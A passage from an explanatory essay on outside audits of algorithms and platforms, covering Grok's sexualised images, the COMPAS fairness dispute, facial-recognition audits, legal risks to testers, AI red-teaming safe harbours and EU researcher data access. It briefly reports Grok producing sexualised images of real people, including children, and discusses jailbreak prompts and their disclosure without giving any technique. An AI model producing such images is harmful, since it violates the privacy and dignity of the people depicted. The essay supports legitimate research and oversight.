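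X acted quickly at first, restricting image-making to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it said Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Conger and colleagues noted that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible.

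Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The New York Times and the CCDH published their figures on 22 January, so these cannot have caused X's restrictions or Ofcom's decision. Victims' complaints, news reports and pressure from governments came first, and AI Forensics' early work may have added to them.

Ofcom then used the outsiders' method. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok through accounts Ofcom ran, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom can demand documents from X, but these might not have shown how the service behaved in use.

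Enforcement has been slower. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had broken privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional decision (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). Virginia and Oregon sued in November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). At the start of December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case.

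### When both sides have the numbers

The Grok counts differed because people defined "sexualised" differently. In the dispute over COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, people agreed on the data but still disagreed about what "fair" meant.

For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked whether prosecutors had charged them with a new crime within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as predictions that a defendant would reoffend.

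| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, charged again | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, not charged again | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who were not charged again, ProPublica found that 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had received a higher score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). It concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

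Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by comparing defendants who had received higher scores. Of these, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) were charged again. A higher score therefore meant about the same for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. This is a serious reply, because a judge sees the score and doesn't know what the defendant will do later. If Northpointe had set different thresholds for Black and white defendants to equalise ProPublica's measure, the same label would have implied a different risk for each group.

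Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, soon showed that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of higher-scoring people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders who received a higher score, then the share of non-reoffenders who received a higher score is

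*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the defendants to whom COMPAS gave a higher score had reoffended, and 65% of those who reoffended had received a higher score. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS would still have given a higher score to 46% of Black defendants and 28% of white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in reoffending rates, and does not show that Northpointe built a faulty score.

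It also does not show that the score was harmless. The records count new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records overstate *p* for them, and Northpointe's comparison relies on those records as much as ProPublica's does. A person who would not have reoffended also has good reason to care about ProPublica's figure, whatever its cause.

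ProPublica had published its data, so critics could check it. In 2019 Matias Barenstein reported that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off inconsistently and so kept too many reoffenders in the data. The error inflated the reoffending rates but made little difference to the 45% and 23% figures.

The fourth premise therefore holds for many questions about patterns, including some that the organisation or its regulator had not asked. It is weaker for questions about causes. Auditors also cannot use outside data to determine which standard of fairness a court or city should adopt, but they can at least state their own standard in advance and report the results under the main alternative.

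### Whether publicity changes behaviour

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* is unusual because it includes companies that the original audit had not named. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for women with darker skin:

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
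| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal, and all had lower error rates than the two that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos. This is good evidence that being named made a difference, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The sample was also only five companies, and the named ones may have concentrated on the task they expected auditors to repeat.

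Repeating the test also made it possible to check companies' claims about their progress. IBM had answered the first audit by announcing an almost tenfold reduction in errors, based on its own tests of a new version. Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had only halved.

Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing among other things that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software. It stopped selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020, but the decision can be only partly attributed to the audit, because protests over the murder of George Floyd were then putting pressure on all sellers of the technology.

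Most other evidence consists of single cases without a comparison. One persuasive case is Instacart, which ended its price tests in the month of the audit, although it might have had other reasons. Raji and colleagues list moratoriums, lawsuits and redesigned algorithms that followed outside investigations. Such lists can't show how often publicity works, since audits that companies ignored are less likely to appear on them. Raji and colleagues also describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a test devised by the American Civil Liberties Union to advertise itself as "100% accurate" for all groups.

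Some companies change nothing that outsiders can detect. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion and went on selling COMPAS. In 2021 Imana and colleagues measured skew in the delivery of job advertisements on Facebook, two years after other researchers had publicly reported skewed delivery there. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system to even out who sees housing advertisements.

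## Legal risk, retaliation and ethics in testing without consent

Companies sometimes retaliate against outsiders who test their systems. Whether adversarial audits are worthwhile, as the fifth premise claims, depends partly on what happens to the testers and partly on the harm they may do to companies and bystanders. In the United States, testers who break a website's rules are now unlikely to be prosecuted for it, but they can still lose their accounts or be sued.

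### Legal tools against testers

Most online services have terms of service, a contract that people accept by using the service. The terms often forbid fake accounts, false information and scraping, so researchers who run sock-puppet accounts usually break them. A company can close the accounts without going to court, or sue for breach of contract.

US researchers also used to fear prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. If a website's terms define what is authorised, giving a false name to a job site could be a crime. Academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination challenged this reading in court before they began. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, also worked on the 2021 cooperative audit of pymetrics.

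In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that such terms do not adequately warn people that they might be committing a crime, and that punishing breaches would come close to letting private companies write criminal law, according to MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020). Breaking the terms could still lead to a civil claim, as Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) noted. The ruling also does not bind courts elsewhere, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020).

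The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the Sandvig case, concluded in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the act. That is a natural reading, but the Court left open in a footnote whether contracts, or only technical barriers, can limit authorisation. Testers who get round a password face more legal risk than those who read public pages.

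Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption that researchers had requested to study bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

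European rules vary more by country. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that involves breaching a security measure. The UK's Computer Misuse Act applies even when no security measure is breached, and it has no public-interest defence. EU law also restricts copying large parts of a database, although a 2019 directive lets research organisations analyse material they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. Journalists and campaign groups may not qualify for this exception. Testers who collect personal data must also comply with the GDPR, which makes some allowances for research and journalism.

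Testers who publish their findings can be sued for defamation. In the United States, a prominent company generally has to prove that a statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England and Ireland, the publisher has to prove that the statement was true, so the same report can be riskier there. X is suing Media Matters, a US watchdog, in Ireland over an article that X calls defamatory. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that a US appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the suit, because Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California.

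### X's lawsuit against the CCDH

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later counted Grok's images, over its reports on hate speech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X argued that the CCDH had broken X's terms of service by scraping, and that the research had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. The institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed briefs supporting the CCDH. X also alleged a violation of the CFAA, as Nayar explained for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

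X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. A contract claim would have let it recover money it lost because of the reports, even if they were true.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 under a California law that lets courts quickly reject claims aimed at speech on public matters. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech", according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned data security. At the appeal hearing on 30 September 2026, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The judges have not yet ruled.

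A victory for the CCDH would probably make it harder for companies to use contract law to recover the cost of bad publicity. It might not settle whether they can sue for the cost of scraping or ask a court to stop the scraping. The CCDH has spent more than three years defending a case that it has so far won.

### Facebook's 2021 actions

Facebook stopped two studies without suing anyone. One was the Ad Observatory, run by researchers at New York University, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others involved, which also cut off their access to Facebook's advertising archive.

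Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later Sam Levine, then the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch had about 1,500 volunteers recording what appeared in their Instagram feeds. Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group in May 2021 that the project broke its terms and data protection law. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, though Facebook denied making one. The group ended the project in July because it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company. No court decided whether either study was lawful.

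### The US visa bans

Governments can also retaliate. On 23 December 2025, the US government imposed visa bans on five people it accused of online censorship. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's British chief executive, according to Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025). Ahmed is a permanent US resident, so he faced detention and deportation. He sued the next day, and on 25 December Judge Broderick temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Ahmed accused officials of punishing him for his research and advocacy. The CCDH published its count of Grok's images less than a month later.

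The bans followed a visa policy that the government announced in May 2025. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, challenged the policy in March 2026, and the case continues. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech by targeting people who favour content moderation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). He accepted that the government's stated aim of protecting Americans from foreign officials who censor them could be legitimate, but found that the policy's unlawful uses substantially outweighed its lawful ones, as the legal blog internetcases explains. On 4 November the court confirmed that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph, according to the docket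 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The bans are only partly evidence about adversarial audits, because they were imposed by the government rather than by an audited organisation, and some of the people affected are campaigners or policymakers who do not test platforms.

### How much research is lost

Reliable counts are scarce because projects that nobody starts leave few traces. A November 2023 headline said that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit, and the figure has been widely repeated. The survey behind it, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research carried out for Reuters, counted projects, not researchers. Its 167 respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most respondents worried about a lawsuit, but many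 had also lost affordable access to X's data, so fear of a lawsuit was not the only cause. People whose work had suffered may also have been more likely to answer.

The evidence on the visa policy includes no such numbers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* describes noncitizens who stopped or narrowed their work, or became reluctant to speak about it. The institute represents the coalition in the case, but the court also found that the policy had harmed the coalition.

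### Ethical objections

Testers who use fake accounts deceive the company. Their best defence is that a company may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, and outside researchers found much higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Courts have accepted some deception by testers. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed a Black woman who had only pretended to want a flat to sue a company that had lied to her about vacancies.

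Deceiving other users is harder to justify. In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum, under invented identities, to see whether they changed people's minds. A sock-puppet audit can usually avoid this because the testers only need to observe through their fake accounts. An ethics board can check that testers deceive people no more than necessary, but a recruiter who reads an invented CV still has no choice about taking part.

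Collecting bystanders' data is a more serious problem. A volunteer who shares her feed cannot consent on behalf of friends whose posts appear in it, so Facebook's privacy argument had some merit in principle, whatever the company's motives. The usual safeguard is to extract only the necessary data on the volunteer's computer and discard the rest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the Ad Observatory's extension and found that it did not collect information about users' friends. This safeguard does not work when a bystander's picture is the evidence. Someone had to look at Grok's images to check the counts, and the people shown had not agreed to that either. Testers can limit who sees such images and delete their copies, but some intrusion remains.

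Tests also use other people's time. At a minute each, the 2,700 CVs needed to detect a gap between selection rates of 10% and 7% would take 45 hours to read. Matched pairs would cut this to about 20 hours. If software reads the CVs, the burden is trivial. Scraping 20,000 pages over a week means one request every 30 seconds, a negligible load for a large platform. But an invented applicant might take an interview place from a real one, so testers should decline invitations immediately.

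Publishing a finding can help people exploit the system. This is rarely a problem for results about discrimination, but a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is dangerous to publish. Testers can tell the company first and publish the type of flaw without the exact prompt. If the company does not fix the flaw, testers have to choose between leaving users uninformed and helping attackers.

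A company can lose customers because of a wrong finding. Suppose outsiders test 100 systems, of which 10 discriminate, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The table shows what they could expect if they published every positive result, and if they repeated each positive test on new data and published only when both results were positive.

| | One test | Repeated test |
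|---|---|---|
| Discriminating systems found | 8 | 6.4 |
| Systems wrongly accused | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of accusations that are wrong | 36% | 3% |

Repeating the test removes most false accusations, but it misses more real cases and does not correct a faulty design. A company shown a draft might spot a design fault, though this also gives it time to threaten a lawsuit. Some errors will remain, but the company usually has the complete data and can publish it to correct them.

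Carefully testing a large company's software without consent does little harm compared with the benefit of discovering that the software treats thousands of people unfairly. This is much less certain when a test takes up many people's time or involves intimate images.

### Safe harbours

Much of the legal risk comes from companies' own terms, so companies could reduce it by promising not to enforce them against careful researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would waive the relevant terms and agree not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or the DMCA. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, offer them an appeal, and restore any accounts suspended by mistake.

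In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing and delete their copies.

Several developers already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for research into any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids, such as producing hate speech. They also insisted that the developer not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image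 generator plagiarised existing work, and did not refund him.

The main difficulty for companies is that malicious users could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who breaks the rules would lose the protection, and that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Withdrawing protection works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine someone's conduct months later, while a company has to decide quickly whether to block a person who is asking for dangerous instructions. Vetting would help with that decision, as long as the company could not exclude its critics.

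A company also can't waive criminal law. Asking an image generator for sexualised pictures of children, even to test whether it refuses, can be illegal. The people who counted Grok's images avoided this problem by studying pictures that others had requested. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce sexualised images of children.

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would get a standard report form and rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered more than security flaws and gave researchers legal protection. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company affected, because the same prompt often works against several developers' models.

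Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, and Cohere allowed stress testing without making explicit legal promises, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop. But each programme can adopt the version for traditional security without the one for AI, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*.

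Legal protections have also mostly been for security research. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for security flaws without permission if they follow certain rules and report what they find. Neither gives much protection to someone who tests hiring software for bias. X has promised to stop forbidding scraping by eligible researchers, but that covers only one platform.

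A company that offers a voluntary safe harbour in effect consents in advance to tests it does not choose. The companies least willing to accept scrutiny have the least reason to offer one, so protecting the testers who most need it would require a law.

### Which systems get tested

Legal risk affects what the public learns about each company. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the safety research they knew of concerned Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account, and OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Researchers also had other reasons to study these models, such as OpenAI's large number of users. But a company that threatens testers may have fewer published faults because fewer people have looked for them.

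The risk also influences which questions researchers ask. Based on informal discussions with colleagues, Longpre et al. report that some may study text instead of images or choose milder attacks. Those discussions left out people whom the risk had deterred altogether, so they may understate the problem. Public web pages are usually the safest thing to study, but they reveal little about systems that personalise results or make decisions behind a login.

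Wealthier organisations can take legal risks that others can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study has a 2% chance of provoking a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend. The expected cost is $10,000, which a large university might accept. A non-profit with $200,000 in the bank faces a 2% chance of ruin, and running several such studies a year would soon make that risk hard to justify. Shared insurance or a legal defence fund could help small groups pay for a lawsuit, but it wouldn't protect researchers from having an account closed or a visa cancelled.

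## Laws that give researchers access to platform data

Lawmakers can remove part of this risk by requiring companies to give researchers data. A company then cannot refuse just because it dislikes the question, and researchers don't need to pose as users. The law compels the company to cooperate, as with mandated transparency, but outsiders decide what to ask, as in an adversarial audit.

Researcher data access is a legal right of qualifying researchers to obtain data from a platform. It matters more now that platforms have withdrawn data they once gave voluntarily. According to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026), Twitter (now X) ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its widely used transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

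Article 40 of the DSA gave independent researchers their first legal right to platform data, according to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026). The right applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The right does not cover a credit agency like Dun & Bradstreet or most suppliers of hiring software. Researchers can use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, children and fundamental rights.

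### What Article 40 requires

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible data, such as public posts | Internal data, such as records of what each user saw |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country |
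| Form of access | Usually a research interface that software can query | Whatever the regulator specifies, such as a secure computer system |

Applicants under paragraph 12 must disclose their funding, be able to protect personal data, and ask only for what their research needs (European Commission, 2025). The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", so platforms could define it narrowly. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Daphne Keller reads the paragraph broadly, as allowing researchers to collect or scrape whatever a platform displays to its users.

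Researchers could learn much more through paragraph 4. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples such as the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of how a platform moderates content. Outsiders can observe some effects of personalisation, testing and moderation, but not the records themselves.

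Researchers may apply through their own country's regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most of the platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the deadline and the form of access. The platform can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial objections can change how the platform provides the data, but they don't automatically justify a refusal.

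The regulator has 80 working days to decide on the application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to propose mediation, which can take another 20 working days to arrange and 40 to complete. A disputed request could therefore take nearly eight months even if everyone met their deadlines and nobody went to court. The regulator can shorten this by declining mediation, which does not bind it.

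### The first requests for internal data

Catalina Goanta, Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) recounts that the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria on 19 February 2026. The regulator found that they had not adequately justified the data they wanted or shown that they could keep it secure. Although they worked full-time at two universities, it also found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

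Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application and applying before regulators had published much guidance. But a university needs lawyers, data protection officers and security staff to prepare a strong application, and small institutions may not have them to spare.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained internal data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes on her talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s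 Digital Services Act* (2026). Nearly a year after the portal opened, researchers had therefore obtained no data under paragraph 4. Some delay is normal for a new procedure, and careful vetting is reasonable when the data include what individuals watched. The results so far are not evidence that platforms will resist, because no request had got far enough for a platform to refuse it.

### The case against X

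Paragraph 12 has a longer history, including the first fine under the DSA. On 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. The failures on researcher access accounted for €40 million of this, according to Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The Commission found that X

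- interpreted too narrowly who was eligible
- reviewed applications badly
- limited how much data researchers could get and for how long
- prohibited them in its terms from collecting data independently.

Researchers pooled their correspondence with X in a tracker. None of the applicants in it obtained direct access from the company, and several got stuck in repeated rounds of questions, according to *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026). People with complaints may be more likely to share their emails, but it is still striking that X admitted none of them.

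X and its owner, Elon Musk, challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026. Meanwhile, X had to propose remedies or risk daily penalties. On 15 June the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged X's action plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission clarified several points that X must consider and accepted the plan on 15 July (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026).

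X promised to process applications faster, charge nothing, and drop contract terms that prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an external audit of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

The promises address the four findings fairly directly but leave X a lot of discretion. X will provide "appropriate volumes" of data, but nobody has defined that term. Its promise on scraping removes a legal threat, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has made no promise about blocking scrapers by technical means.

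The General Court could also annul the decision. On 24 September the US government asked to support X and Musk in court. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction and wrongly looked through X's corporate structure to Musk and his other companies. These arguments mainly concern whom the Commission may hold liable, rather than whether X shut researchers out. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission, in reply, said it had a solid case. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to intervene.

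Researchers have also sued for data themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X, on an interim basis, to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International data about the German election campaign. In March 2026 the news site Tech Policy Press reported that researchers had won a legal fight for X's data under the DSA. Such suits let researchers act without waiting for the Commission, although Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

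The Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both had broken paragraph 12 through burdensome procedures and tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. After a preliminary finding, a company can respond or offer binding commitments, as the shopping platform AliExpress has done. When the Commission described its enforcement of researcher access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was X's.

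### What the research interfaces leave out

Researchers who obtain access can still receive incomplete data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) measures how incomplete by comparing what platforms showed two sock-puppet accounts with what the official research interfaces returned for the same posts.

One account browsed Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential election. The other browsed TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before and just after the German federal election. An AI model picked out political posts and the accounts liked them, which prompted the platforms to recommend more. In over 200 hours, the accounts collected more than 4,000 posts and all the data the platforms sent to the browser.

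Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for these posts in the TikTok Research API and in Meta's equivalent, the Meta Content Library. TikTok's API accepts the number in a video's web address, so matching was simple. Meta's library uses different identifiers, so they had to match posts by account, caption and date, and check 79 posts without captions by hand.

Researchers could reportedly get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure depends on a rule that Meta has since relaxed. Meta's library gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with a minimum number of followers, although Instagram also recommends posts from smaller accounts.

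| Minimum followers | When Meta applied it | Share of the posts seen that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

By the time Bekavac and Mayer queried Meta's library, Meta had therefore already dropped the rule that excluded half of the posts. The current threshold would exclude about one post in 40. Bekavac and Palmieri still cited the 49.35% figure in July 2026 without giving the lower one. But the change supports a different criticism, that Meta decided three times which accounts counted as public and each decision changed what researchers could find out.

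By 4 March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer online, because TikTok had removed them or their authors had deleted or hidden them. Most of the missing 25% were therefore probably unavailable to users too, not just to researchers.

These losses still matter for research on harm, because platforms are especially likely to remove harmful posts. Between 7% and 10% of the vanished TikTok posts had more than a million views, depending on the date of the check. About 46% of the political posts had disappeared, compared with 21% of the others. However, for TikTok the AI model was asked about support for one party, the far-right AfD, so the difference may not hold for political posts in general.

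The interfaces also omit much of the data attached to each post. In an earlier comparison, from July 2023, TikTok's interface provided 32 of the 186 fields that its website sends to a browser, though TikTok may have added fields since. For a single Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer found 236 fields in the browser and 100 in Meta's interface. Many of the missing fields may be trivial, but some have names that suggest warnings, detection of AI-generated content or limits on sharing. A researcher would need that information to find out whether Instagram slowed the spread of a false story.

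Limits on use can be as restrictive as missing data. Meta lets a researcher retrieve 500,000 comments a week. The most commented post shown to the accounts had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to download. Stories, which vanish after a day, never appear in Meta's library because new material takes more than a day to arrive there.

The study covers only two accounts, both in Switzerland and focused on politics, so its percentages do not describe what all users see. Both platforms have also revised their interfaces since. The study can still show that the official data is incomplete, because any post that appeared in a feed but not in that data is a gap, regardless of who saw it.

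### How outsiders can detect missing data

Bekavac and Mayer could find these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves. The interfaces do not show why a post is unavailable, so a researcher who relies on them cannot tell a missing post from one that never existed.

Suppose a researcher asks a platform for every public post about an election and receives 7,500. She can't tell from this whether there were 7,500 or 20,000. If she independently collects 400 posts on the subject and finds 300 of them in the official data, the platform has provided about 75%, and the full number is

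7,500 × 400 / 300 = 10,000

With 400 posts, the margin of error on the 75% is about four percentage points, so the true total is probably between 9,500 and 10,600. Researchers can therefore use a small independent sample to check a much larger official one. The calculation assumes that the 400 posts are typical of the rest. If she collected mainly popular posts, and the platform is more likely to supply those, she would underestimate how much is missing.

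Researchers can discover some gaps in other ways. Meta publishes its follower thresholds, for example, and a whistleblower might reveal an exclusion that a platform had not published. But documentation covers only the exclusions a platform admits, and researchers can't tell from a threshold alone how many posts it removes. To measure the loss, or to find an exclusion nobody has disclosed, outsiders need some data that did not come through the platform's official channel.

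The platforms' terms make this hard. TikTok's research terms prohibit scraping, Meta's prohibit automated collection outside its library, and both restrict combining research data with data from elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their own methods conflict with such terms, but argue that nobody could otherwise check whether platforms comply. The Commission counted a similar prohibition on independent collection among X's failings. If the General Court upholds that finding, Meta's and TikTok's terms will be harder to defend.

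### Whether a regulator could check instead

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the text of Article 40, under which the Commission or the national regulator can, without scraping, require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases. Inspectors could compare everything a platform showed its users, including deleted posts and Stories, with everything it gave researchers. They could measure the losses far more accurately than is possible with two sock-puppet accounts, and learn the reason for each one.

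Regulators can therefore check compelled data by inspection, but independent collection may be the only check open to outsiders. It also has practical advantages over inspection. Inspectors have to know which database to ask for, and they depend partly on the company's engineers to explain what it contains. The Commission took two years to decide its case against X, while two researchers with two accounts produced specific figures for the Commission to investigate at Meta and TikTok. If the Commission inspected a platform and said only that its data were adequate, the public would have to trust that judgement, at a time when the US government is pressing the Commission to back down. With an independent sample, outsiders could check both the platform's data and the Commission's judgement of them.

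The planned audit of X could combine both methods. Checking only that X has an application form and a new contract will show little about what data researchers receive. Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit to compare X's official data with what users see, which would be a better test.

### Privacy, security and cost

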